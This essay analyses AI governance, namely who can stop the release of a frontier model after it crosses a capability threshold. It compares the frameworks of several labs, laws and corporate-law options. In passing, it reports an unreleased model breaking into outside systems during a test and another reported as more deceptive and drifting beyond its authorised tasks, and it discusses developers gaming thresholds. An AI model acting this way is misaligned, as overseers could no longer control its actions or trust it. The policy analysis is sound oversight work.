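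The current policy recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" for safety, ideally with third parties deciding whether each argument is good enough. If Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model past its research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it promises to delay its own models until it has such an argument.

Good evaluations are still needed when the burden is reversed, because the developer will use them to make its case and would still benefit from tests that find nothing. But the developer has a reason to prepare better evidence, since doubt no longer works in its favour. Reversing the burden also produces more false alarms. METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed that the conclusion was right. Under a strict version of this rule, Anthropic would have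 lost control of a model that METR considered very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

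## Who decides today when an AI threshold is reached

When Anthropic declared on November 10, 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, the company took on some extra duties. Its chief executive still had the final say over what it would build and release.

Other people can take part in such a decision in several ways. An adviser makes a recommendation, which the decision-maker can ignore. A body with a right to notice must be told about the decision, sometimes only after it is made. A body with a veto can block a plan but can't put its own in place. A transfer gives somebody else the authority to decide. Developers' safety frameworks include many provisions for advice and notice, a few for vetoes and none for transfers.

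### How Anthropic decides

Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* that Anthropic has followed since July 8, 2026, the company's own specialists assess its models and draft a risk report. Colleagues criticise the draft, and trusted outsiders usually do too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with any development or deployment plans. They send their decision, the report and the staff's criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which at this point have a right to be notified but not to approve or refuse the decision.

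Anthropic's board and the Trust gain a veto only when *marginal risk analysis* plays a major role in a decision to go ahead with a model, because both must then approve the risk report. Marginal risk analysis is Anthropic's term for arguing that releasing a model would add little danger because a competitor's model already poses a similar risk. For example, a new model might give terrorists real help with a biological weapon when a competitor's model already gives them almost as much.

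This is the closest any of the frameworks comes to a contingent control right. But the trigger is the kind of argument the leaders rely on, not what the model can do, and the leaders have some influence over whether the trigger applies. They don't need the argument as long as they judge the total risk to be low, as Anthropic did for automated research in both February and August. If people disagree about whether the argument played a major role, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy.

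Crossing the research threshold changes less about who takes part. Anthropic plans to respond with ambitious security research, thorough records of its AI development and systematic checks on how its models behave. It must also get an outside review of any risk report whose public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Since the board and the Trust normally receive the report only after the leaders have approved it, the model may already be in use when the review arrives. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the board and the Trust begin theirs.

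The Trust now has better access to information. Since April 29, 2026, it has been able to request an outside review, and Anthropic has needed its approval to choose the reviewers. The company must also brief it regularly on training, test results and safeguards. Once Anthropic has passed the research threshold, the trustees can make an outside review compulsory by deciding on their own that a public report leaves out too much. At least 200 employees also see the full report and can complain anonymously if they think the company is breaking its policy. The trustees should therefore have a good chance of finding out about a dangerous model, but they can usually stop one only through the board.

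Anthropic can also change the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic changed the definition of the research threshold twice in 2026. In April, it clarified that the threshold meant a doubling in the overall pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. On July 8, it added that the threshold would not be met if the overall pace was steady or slowing, even if AI was making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. METR thinks Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15, one week later.

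Both changes have a reasonable explanation. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admits is difficult to define. But Anthropic needed only its own board's approval to make the changes, while a borrower that wanted to clarify its loan covenant a week before a test would need the bank's approval.

### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

The April 15, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

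According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Staff first write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews both reports, estimates the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy the model. Leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, so the group's role is advisory even for a model at the Critical level.

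The board's Safety and Security Committee has a stronger position. In September 2024, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee that could delay a launch over safety concerns, as Peters reported for The Verge. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and Sam Altman was no longer a member. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it.

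That gives the committee more direct power over a release than Anthropic's Trust has in most cases. But the committee has this veto at every capability level, so its power does not grow when a model crosses a threshold. Its members also learn about safety tests for major releases from briefings by the company's leaders, whose decision they may have to block.

### The three frameworks compared

Google DeepMind (2025) uses "early-warning evaluations" to detect when a model is nearing a critical capability level, and applies some safeguards before the model gets there. It then explicitly determines whether the risk is acceptable. On April 17, 2026, it added a new kind of level, the "tracked capability level", in some domains. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, a governance body within the company decided whether to approve a general release. In that version, the company also stated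 that it aimed to notify governments if a model posed a serious, unaddressed risk to public safety.

| | Anthropic, version of July 8, 2026 | OpenAI, version of April 15, 2025 | Google DeepMind, version of April 17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests | Its own specialists, with some outside help | Its own staff, with some outside help | Its own staff, with some outside help |
| Declares the threshold met | The company | The company | The company |
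| Judges the safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group advises, leadership decides | The company |
| Approves deployment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership | An internal governance body, at least in the 2025 version |
| Can block it | Board and Trust, if a marginal-risk argument plays a major role | Safety and Security Committee, at any capability level | Nobody outside the company |
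| What a threshold adds | Security and monitoring work, and outside review of heavily redacted reports | Safeguards before release or, at Critical, during development | Safety and security measures |

When a model crosses a capability threshold, all of these frameworks leave the same people in charge and give them more duties. Those people usually judge whether they have met those duties.

### What the developers did

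On August 7, 2026, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, which says the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI based this conclusion on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. It treated its own doubt as enough to act on, which is much more cautious than waiting for proof that the model was dangerous.

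On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) while it strengthened its safeguards. This fits the framework's rule about safeguards during development. But the pause also followed an incident in which an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It is hard to tell how much the threshold and the incident each contributed to the pause.

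While OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework, it dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the team's work to other groups. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports the team's dissolution, but it is a machine-written summary, so the details may be unreliable. The reorganisation did not necessarily make the tests worse, but management decided both to reorganise and to rewrite the framework.

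A month later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). These tests examine how a model tends to behave, whereas capability evaluations measure what it can do. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

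OpenAI set the standard, tested the model against it and took the loss when the model failed. The reported facts don't include a transfer of authority, whether the standard was a fixed rule the company followed or a flexible one that left Jain and her colleagues discretion. The case is good evidence that a developer's leaders will sometimes hold back a valuable product without an outsider forcing them to. The delay was fairly short, though, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

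Anthropic also slowed down after declaring its threshold met. On November 30, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving later ones.

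The dates suggest that these steps are linked to the threshold. But the policy does not require any of them just because Anthropic has crossed it, because the company's promises to delay also depend on what its competitors are doing. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei described the pretraining delay as proactive. He said its main purposes were to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it.

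In October, Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would admit embedded evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, it was slowing down modestly on its own. The written commitments were a poor guide to what the company's leaders would do. The leaders were more cautious than the documents suggested, but they could as easily be less cautious next time. Amodei called the 14-day wait experimental, and nobody outside the company has a right to insist on it.

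### When the government took control

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. For those 19 days, an outside party controlled whether Anthropic could deploy them. That is much closer to a transfer of deployment authority than anything in the developers' frameworks.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) analyses the case. Export controls give officials broad discretion to restrict technology for national security reasons, so the department could act without Anthropic declaring that a model had crossed a threshold in its own policy.

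An executive order from the same month created a "voluntary framework" in which the government gets access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that developers now face one in practice. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The rules for using this influence are largely secret. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Secrecy has one advantage, which is that a developer can't easily tune its test results to stay below a threshold it doesn't know. But the developer also can't tell what it must do to keep control or get it back, and the public can't tell whether officials are responding to danger or something else, such as a political dispute. A covenant protects the borrower from this uncertainty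 by limiting the lender to conditions both sides have agreed on.

The Commerce Department showed that an outsider can take a model off the market quickly, but not that the outsider will choose the right model or allow it back at the right time. The government was able to make this decision without publishing a threshold. Developers have published thresholds, but reaching one does not transfer the decision to anyone new.

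### Evaluators inside the companies

Since the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators have also worked inside the companies. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give embedded evaluators from several organisations about as much access as the company's internal risk teams have. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how much AI research AI systems do by themselves.

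OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models.

| Evaluators | What they can see | What they can publish | Right to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what employees can see | Their own reports, which Anthropic can't veto but can redact narrowly | None announced |
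| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR | Less than METR | None announced |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay | None announced |

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. The two have similar access, but a bank examiner reports to an agency that can remove managers or close the bank. METR can only report its findings to the public and rely on the company, its directors or a government to act.

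Publicity may still have some effect. Anthropic declared its research threshold met five days after METR published its review, although the company had already warned investors that this might happen soon. Zinner notes that Anthropic was still evaluating what the declaration implied.

The evaluators' access also depends on the companies' consent. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators voluntarily and unilaterally. None of these arrangements began because a model had crossed a threshold.

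### What the law requires at a threshold

GovAI points out that laws in California, New York and the European Union build on the developers' frameworks. This helps explain why the laws, like the frameworks, leave most decisions with the developer.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its strictest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

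Under the law, the state can sue a company that promises safeguards at a certain capability level and then releases a model without them. But no state official has to approve the release, and the company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore enforces the duties that a threshold adds, but leaves the release decision with the company.

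The final version of New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and is due to take effect in January 2027. The legislature's original version would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Even under that rule, the developer would have judged the risk first, and the state would have had to sue if it disagreed.

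Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory sets its own risk levels, decides whether a model's risks are acceptable, and promises not to proceed if they aren't. It must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model but does not need the office's approval to release it. OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28 to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. Its Preparedness Framework, with the decision roles described above, remains the foundation.

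The AI Act goes further than the code by letting the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Act also presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has capabilities that can pose a systemic risk. Crossing this threshold gives the developer extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents, but the developer can still release it. To take the model off the market, the Commission has to build its own case and decide to act, as bank supervisors did before Congress introduced deadlines in 1991.

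## Could a capability threshold transfer deployment authority?

None of the main safety frameworks transfers the decision about a dangerous model to someone else, but a developer could write a clause that does. The clause below is an example with invented numbers.

1. Before the company uses a new frontier model for anything except testing, an outside evaluator gives the model 1,000 hacking tasks that the company has not seen. The company supplies its best tools and instructions for the test.
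2. If the model completes at least 50% of the tasks, the evaluator notifies the company and the recipient the same day.
3. For 90 days after the notice, the recipient alone decides who may use the model inside the company and whether the company may release it.
4. The recipient can renew its control for another 90 days, any number of times, if it publishes its reasons.
5. Control returns to the company's leaders when the recipient finds the safeguards good enough, or when 90 days pass without a renewal.
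6. The company can dispute the result. A second evaluator then repeats the test within 14 days, and the recipient keeps control in the meantime. A score below 50% on the repeat ends the transfer.
7. If the company refuses the test or withholds access, the recipient gains control as if the model had scored 50%.
8. Nobody can change these terms without the recipient's consent.

Under the fifth term, a recipient that does nothing loses control. The American rules for the weakest banks set the opposite default, because the supervisor has to renew its decision every 90 days to keep the bank open. The bank version is probably safer for a model that could do permanent damage, though a negligent recipient could then block a harmless model indefinitely.

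### Four cases

Suppose the company plans to launch a model on March 15, and on March 1 the evaluator reports a score of 56%. With 1,000 tasks, a score that far above the threshold is very unlikely to be due to luck. If the model really is dangerous, the recipient might let the company's security staff use it to find weaknesses in their own systems, but refuse a release until the company can detect customers who use it for attacks. If that takes until May 30, the launch is about 11 weeks late.

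Now suppose the score is 52% only because the scoring program gave the model credit for tasks it hadn't completed. The developer disputes the result, the second evaluator finds a true score of 44%, and the launch can still go ahead around March 15. A false alarm is harder to correct if the score is right but the model is harmless, for example because real companies have defences that the tasks lack. A repeat test would give the same score, so only the recipient can decide to end the transfer early. A borrower in this position would offer its bank a fee or a higher interest rate. The developer could afford to pay too, but a safety body that accepted money for its approval would be taking a bribe. The developer has to persuade it with evidence instead, which may take longer.

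If the evaluator fails to draw out the model's full ability and reports 46%, authority does not transfer, and the leaders launch a dangerous model on schedule. An extra term could let the recipient order a new test whenever it sees new evidence, such as customers achieving more with the model than the evaluator did. That would limit the damage only if the company could still withdraw the model.

When the company disputes a result, either its leaders or the recipient must have control until the second evaluator reports. If the leaders kept control, they would have a reason to dispute every result and launch in the meantime. Suppose a two-week delay costs $200 million and the first result has a 70% chance of being right. Giving the recipient control is then worth the delay if a dangerous model would do more than about $290 million of damage in those two weeks ($200 million / 0.7), and a single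 large cyberattack can do more damage than that.

### Choosing the recipient

| Recipient | Information | Speed | Likely bias | Liability | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | Company records, mostly through its leaders | Can meet within a day | Towards shareholders and colleagues | Courts rarely punish directors for honest mistakes | Already acts for the company |
| Trust | Whatever the company must tell it | Slower, since trustees have other jobs | No financial stake, but little reason to start a fight | Depends on the trust agreement | Only what the charter or a contract gives it |
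| Outside evaluator | Best on the model, weaker on the business | Fast if it already works inside | Needs the company's goodwill to keep its access | Either side might sue unless the contract protects it | Only what the charter or a contract gives it |
| Government agency | Poor unless a law forces disclosure | Fast in an emergency, otherwise slow | Political pressure | Hard to sue for damages | Can bind every developer if a statute allows it |

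The evaluator should not receive deployment authority, even though it knows the most about the model, because it would then gain power by reporting a high score. The company would also have more reason to pressure it. The evaluator should send its results directly to whoever would receive the authority, whereas OpenAI's safety committee gets evaluation results from the company's leaders.

A board committee seems best suited to hold deployment authority for the first 90 days, because it can act immediately and a court would have little doubt about its authority. But its members work closely with the chief executive, and shareholders usually decide whether they keep their seats, though a trust could appoint them instead. An agency would be better for renewals, when there is more time and the company's leaders have had three months to persuade the committee. The record of bank supervisors suggests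 the agency would also need a deadline.

Liability can distort any recipient's judgment. If victims can sue the recipient for approving a model but the developer can't sue it for refusing one, it will refuse too often. The developer might also try to escape blame by saying that the recipient approved the release. Amodei argues that complying with AI regulation should not protect a company from liability, and that courts should divide responsibility according to fault. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage and agrees with it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Under Amodei's principle, the developer would still be liable for careless safeguards after a recipient had approved them.

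### Where the comparison with lending breaks down

A lender that waives a breach too easily loses its own money, whereas a safety body that approves a dangerous model may lose only its reputation. Judges and central bankers also have no stake in the important decisions they make, but long terms and published reasons help keep them careful. Deployment authority could instead go to a party that does bear losses, such as an insurer. It would examine a model much as a bank examines a borrower, but its losses would stop at its policy limit. If it had insured $1 billion of damage and the model could do $100 billion, it would have no financial reason to care about the other $99 billion.

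The people whom a model might harm also take no part in negotiations between the developer and the recipient, so a recipient that shared in the developer's gains might agree to a release that did more damage to others than it earned. The eighth term of the sample clause would not prevent this, because the recipient consents. OpenAI and Microsoft abandoned their AGI clause without needing anyone else's permission. A better clause would require the recipient to announce a waiver in advance, or would give a public official, such as a state attorney general, the right to object.

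Lenders can usually correct a mistake, since a bank that waives one breach can refuse to waive the next. But if a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy and run it, and nobody can recall the copies. Most leading American models stay on computers that their developers control, so the developers can withdraw them. The sample clause could therefore require approval from one body for a reversible release and from two for the publication of weights.

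Some harm may not require a release. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that thieves could take a developer's methods or an unreleased model. The sample clause covers internal use, but it doesn't let the recipient order better security for a model still in training.

If one developer holds back a dangerous model for 90 days and another releases a similar one, the public faces the danger anyway, and the more careful company loses customers. A lender doesn't have this problem, because if it stops one borrower from building a risky factory, a rival's factory won't cost it anything. A clause could excuse a developer whose competitors had already released something as dangerous, but then each company could wait for another to go first.

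Westover replies that a company that makes a real sacrifice to slow down shows others it is serious, which makes it easier to agree on limits for everyone. Westover estimates the American lead over China at several months. The delay from a single transfer might fit within that lead, but repeated renewals would use it up unless other countries slowed down too.

### How far a Delaware company can bind its board

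Delaware law governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company. Under section 141(a) of the state's corporation law, a board of directors manages the company unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. A charter could therefore give the decision whether to release a powerful model to a committee, a trust or an outsider. Whoever receives the board's powers this way also takes on the board's duties. At a public benefit corporation, those duties allow them to refuse a dangerous release.

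The law has been less clear on how much authority a board can give away by contract. In 2014 the investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement that gave its founder and controlling shareholder, Ken Moelis, what Kerri Ann Law calls "sweeping approval rights over most company decisions" in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Controversial Moelis Decision*. A pension fund that owned shares sued about nine years later. In February 2024 Laster, the judge in the Trados case, struck down several of these rights because they took too much authority from the board without being in the charter.

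Delaware's legislature responded with section 122(18), which took effect on August 1, 2024 and expressly allows companies to make such agreements with their shareholders. According to Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*, the terms must be ones the charter could lawfully have contained and must not break any other mandatory rule of Delaware law. The amendment covers older agreements but not lawsuits that were already pending, so the Moelis case continued under the old law.

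On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision, as Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) report in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*. It held that the pension fund had waited too long to sue, under a doctrine called *laches*. The delay would not have barred the suit if the terms had been void, meaning they could never have had legal effect. But Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* explains that the court found them at most voidable, because the company could have adopted the same terms by amending its charter. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether the agreement was valid.

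The charter is still the safest place for an AI clause. A contract under section 122(18) is the next best option, but the other party has to be a current or prospective shareholder. Anthropic's Trust already owns a share, so the company could probably give it a veto over certain releases by contract. METR would need its own share, perhaps one that carries no right to profits, like the Trust's, or would have to rely on an ordinary commercial contract. Companies routinely accept loan covenants, which are contracts of that kind, but one that gave an outsider the whole decision on the company's main product would be easier to attack in court. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) predicts that the ruling will make such agreements harder to challenge in practice, so a shareholder who disliked an AI clause would have reason to sue early.

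Even if the clause is valid, the leaders could breach it by releasing a model. A court could then order them to withdraw the model or pay damages, but neither remedy would retrieve published weights. A board and its shareholders can also usually amend a charter, so the recipient would need a veto over changes to the clause.

A statute could apply to every developer in the country, including those that would never sign such a clause. It could require them to give evaluators access, punish a forbidden release and protect the recipient from lawsuits. The developer and the recipient could not agree to cancel it. But it would do little about developers abroad, and a later legislature could repeal it.

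### Amodei's plan and its rivals

Amodei proposed an "early outline" of such a statute in November 2026. It would require developers to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, and to admit embedded evaluators. Government agencies or evaluators they license would test the models. If a release, internal use or a training run posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block it through a "well-defined administrative process" meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

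The plan also includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend this period substantially. The government could also block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the combination close to a "license to train", because the agency could act even if no disaster was imminent. This is the closest current proposal to a contingent control right, since crossing a capability threshold would transfer authority to an agency.

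| Proposal | Condition | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's capability thresholds | A model reaches a threshold without matching safeguards | An agency can block its training or deployment |
| Amodei's waiting period | A developer has a much more capable model | It can't use the model to improve later ones for 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | A model is unsafe | The federal government can block it |
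| OpenAI's shared limits | AI reaches an agreed level relative to people | Developers prove their safeguards before going further |
| Pachocki's loss limits | A model's training loss reaches an agreed level | Developers wait until they can understand and monitor AI well enough |
| Compute cap | None | Developers always limit the computing power they use to make AI more capable |

The Senate draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the bill would override much state law and make it very hard for the government to block a model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter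 better. His November plan would leave states free to go further in most areas.

Parekh points out that OpenAI's own proposal includes no government role and no enforcer. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a trigger that developers could adopt individually. It uses *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first main stage of training, so a lower loss usually means a stronger model. Developers can calculate it precisely, which is an advantage over a vague threshold, but it doesn't measure what the model learns in later training. Kaplan (2026) notes this limitation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where Anthropic published its own loss figures in response.

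Developers could also manipulate loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a developer could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text poorly, so its loss would stay high enough to be permitted. They still consider loss harder to manipulate than a written argument that a model is safe.

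David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. He argued that the fixed costs would be especially unsuitable for the many small custom models that businesses now use (VandeHei and Allen 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Legislators could address much of this objection by covering only the largest developers, as California's strictest duties do. Some safety advocates would object to that exemption, because people can download small models and remove their safeguards.

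Other critics think the plan is too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the government's power to block models, despite the disputes it would cause, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. But he also wants an early pause in AI research and an international agreement, and doubts that a slowdown in one country can make the risk very small. His modelling suggests a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. These estimates are very uncertain and assume the wait applies to every model improvement, however small.

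### The case for fixed rules

Westover objects to any system that requires auditors to judge whether each model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgments that are hard to defend. Companies would press to continue, so auditors might approve dangerous models and give the public false confidence. Auditors might also favour some companies over others, and even an accurate auditor might act too late.

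Most of these objections also apply to the sample clause. Its trigger is a test score, but its recipient still has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Westover would prefer temporary fixed rules, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers spend no more than 15% of their computing power on making AI more capable. In their example, a company starts at 64%. They roughly estimate that the cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely fast AI progress, by a year if it began in January 2027. An auditor would only have to check how the company used its computers.

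A cap of this kind would slow harmless research as much as dangerous research, and a company couldn't get more freedom by making its models safer. According to Parekh, that is why Amodei prefers capability thresholds. The choice depends mainly on how good the tests are. As long as experts can't agree whether a developer has crossed a threshold, a fixed rule has the advantage that everyone knows when it applies. Amodei's waiting period combines the two approaches, since only an extension beyond the first 60 to 90 days requires a judgment about whether the model is safe.

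### The case for leaving the leaders in charge

Sacks has also argued that developers should make sure their own technology is safe, and told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Leaders know their models better than any outsider, can act within hours and lose money if customers stop trusting them. They have also voluntarily held back valuable models. While Anthropic delayed its next training run, staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Amodei said he would extend the delay if safety and security were not good enough by January.

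But Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days, far shorter than the one Amodei recommended for the law. The Straits Times article attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. A leader may sincerely want a stricter rule for everyone and still be unwilling to follow it while competitors don't, so his restraint is weak evidence against a binding law. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, but the leaders decide whether to release them.
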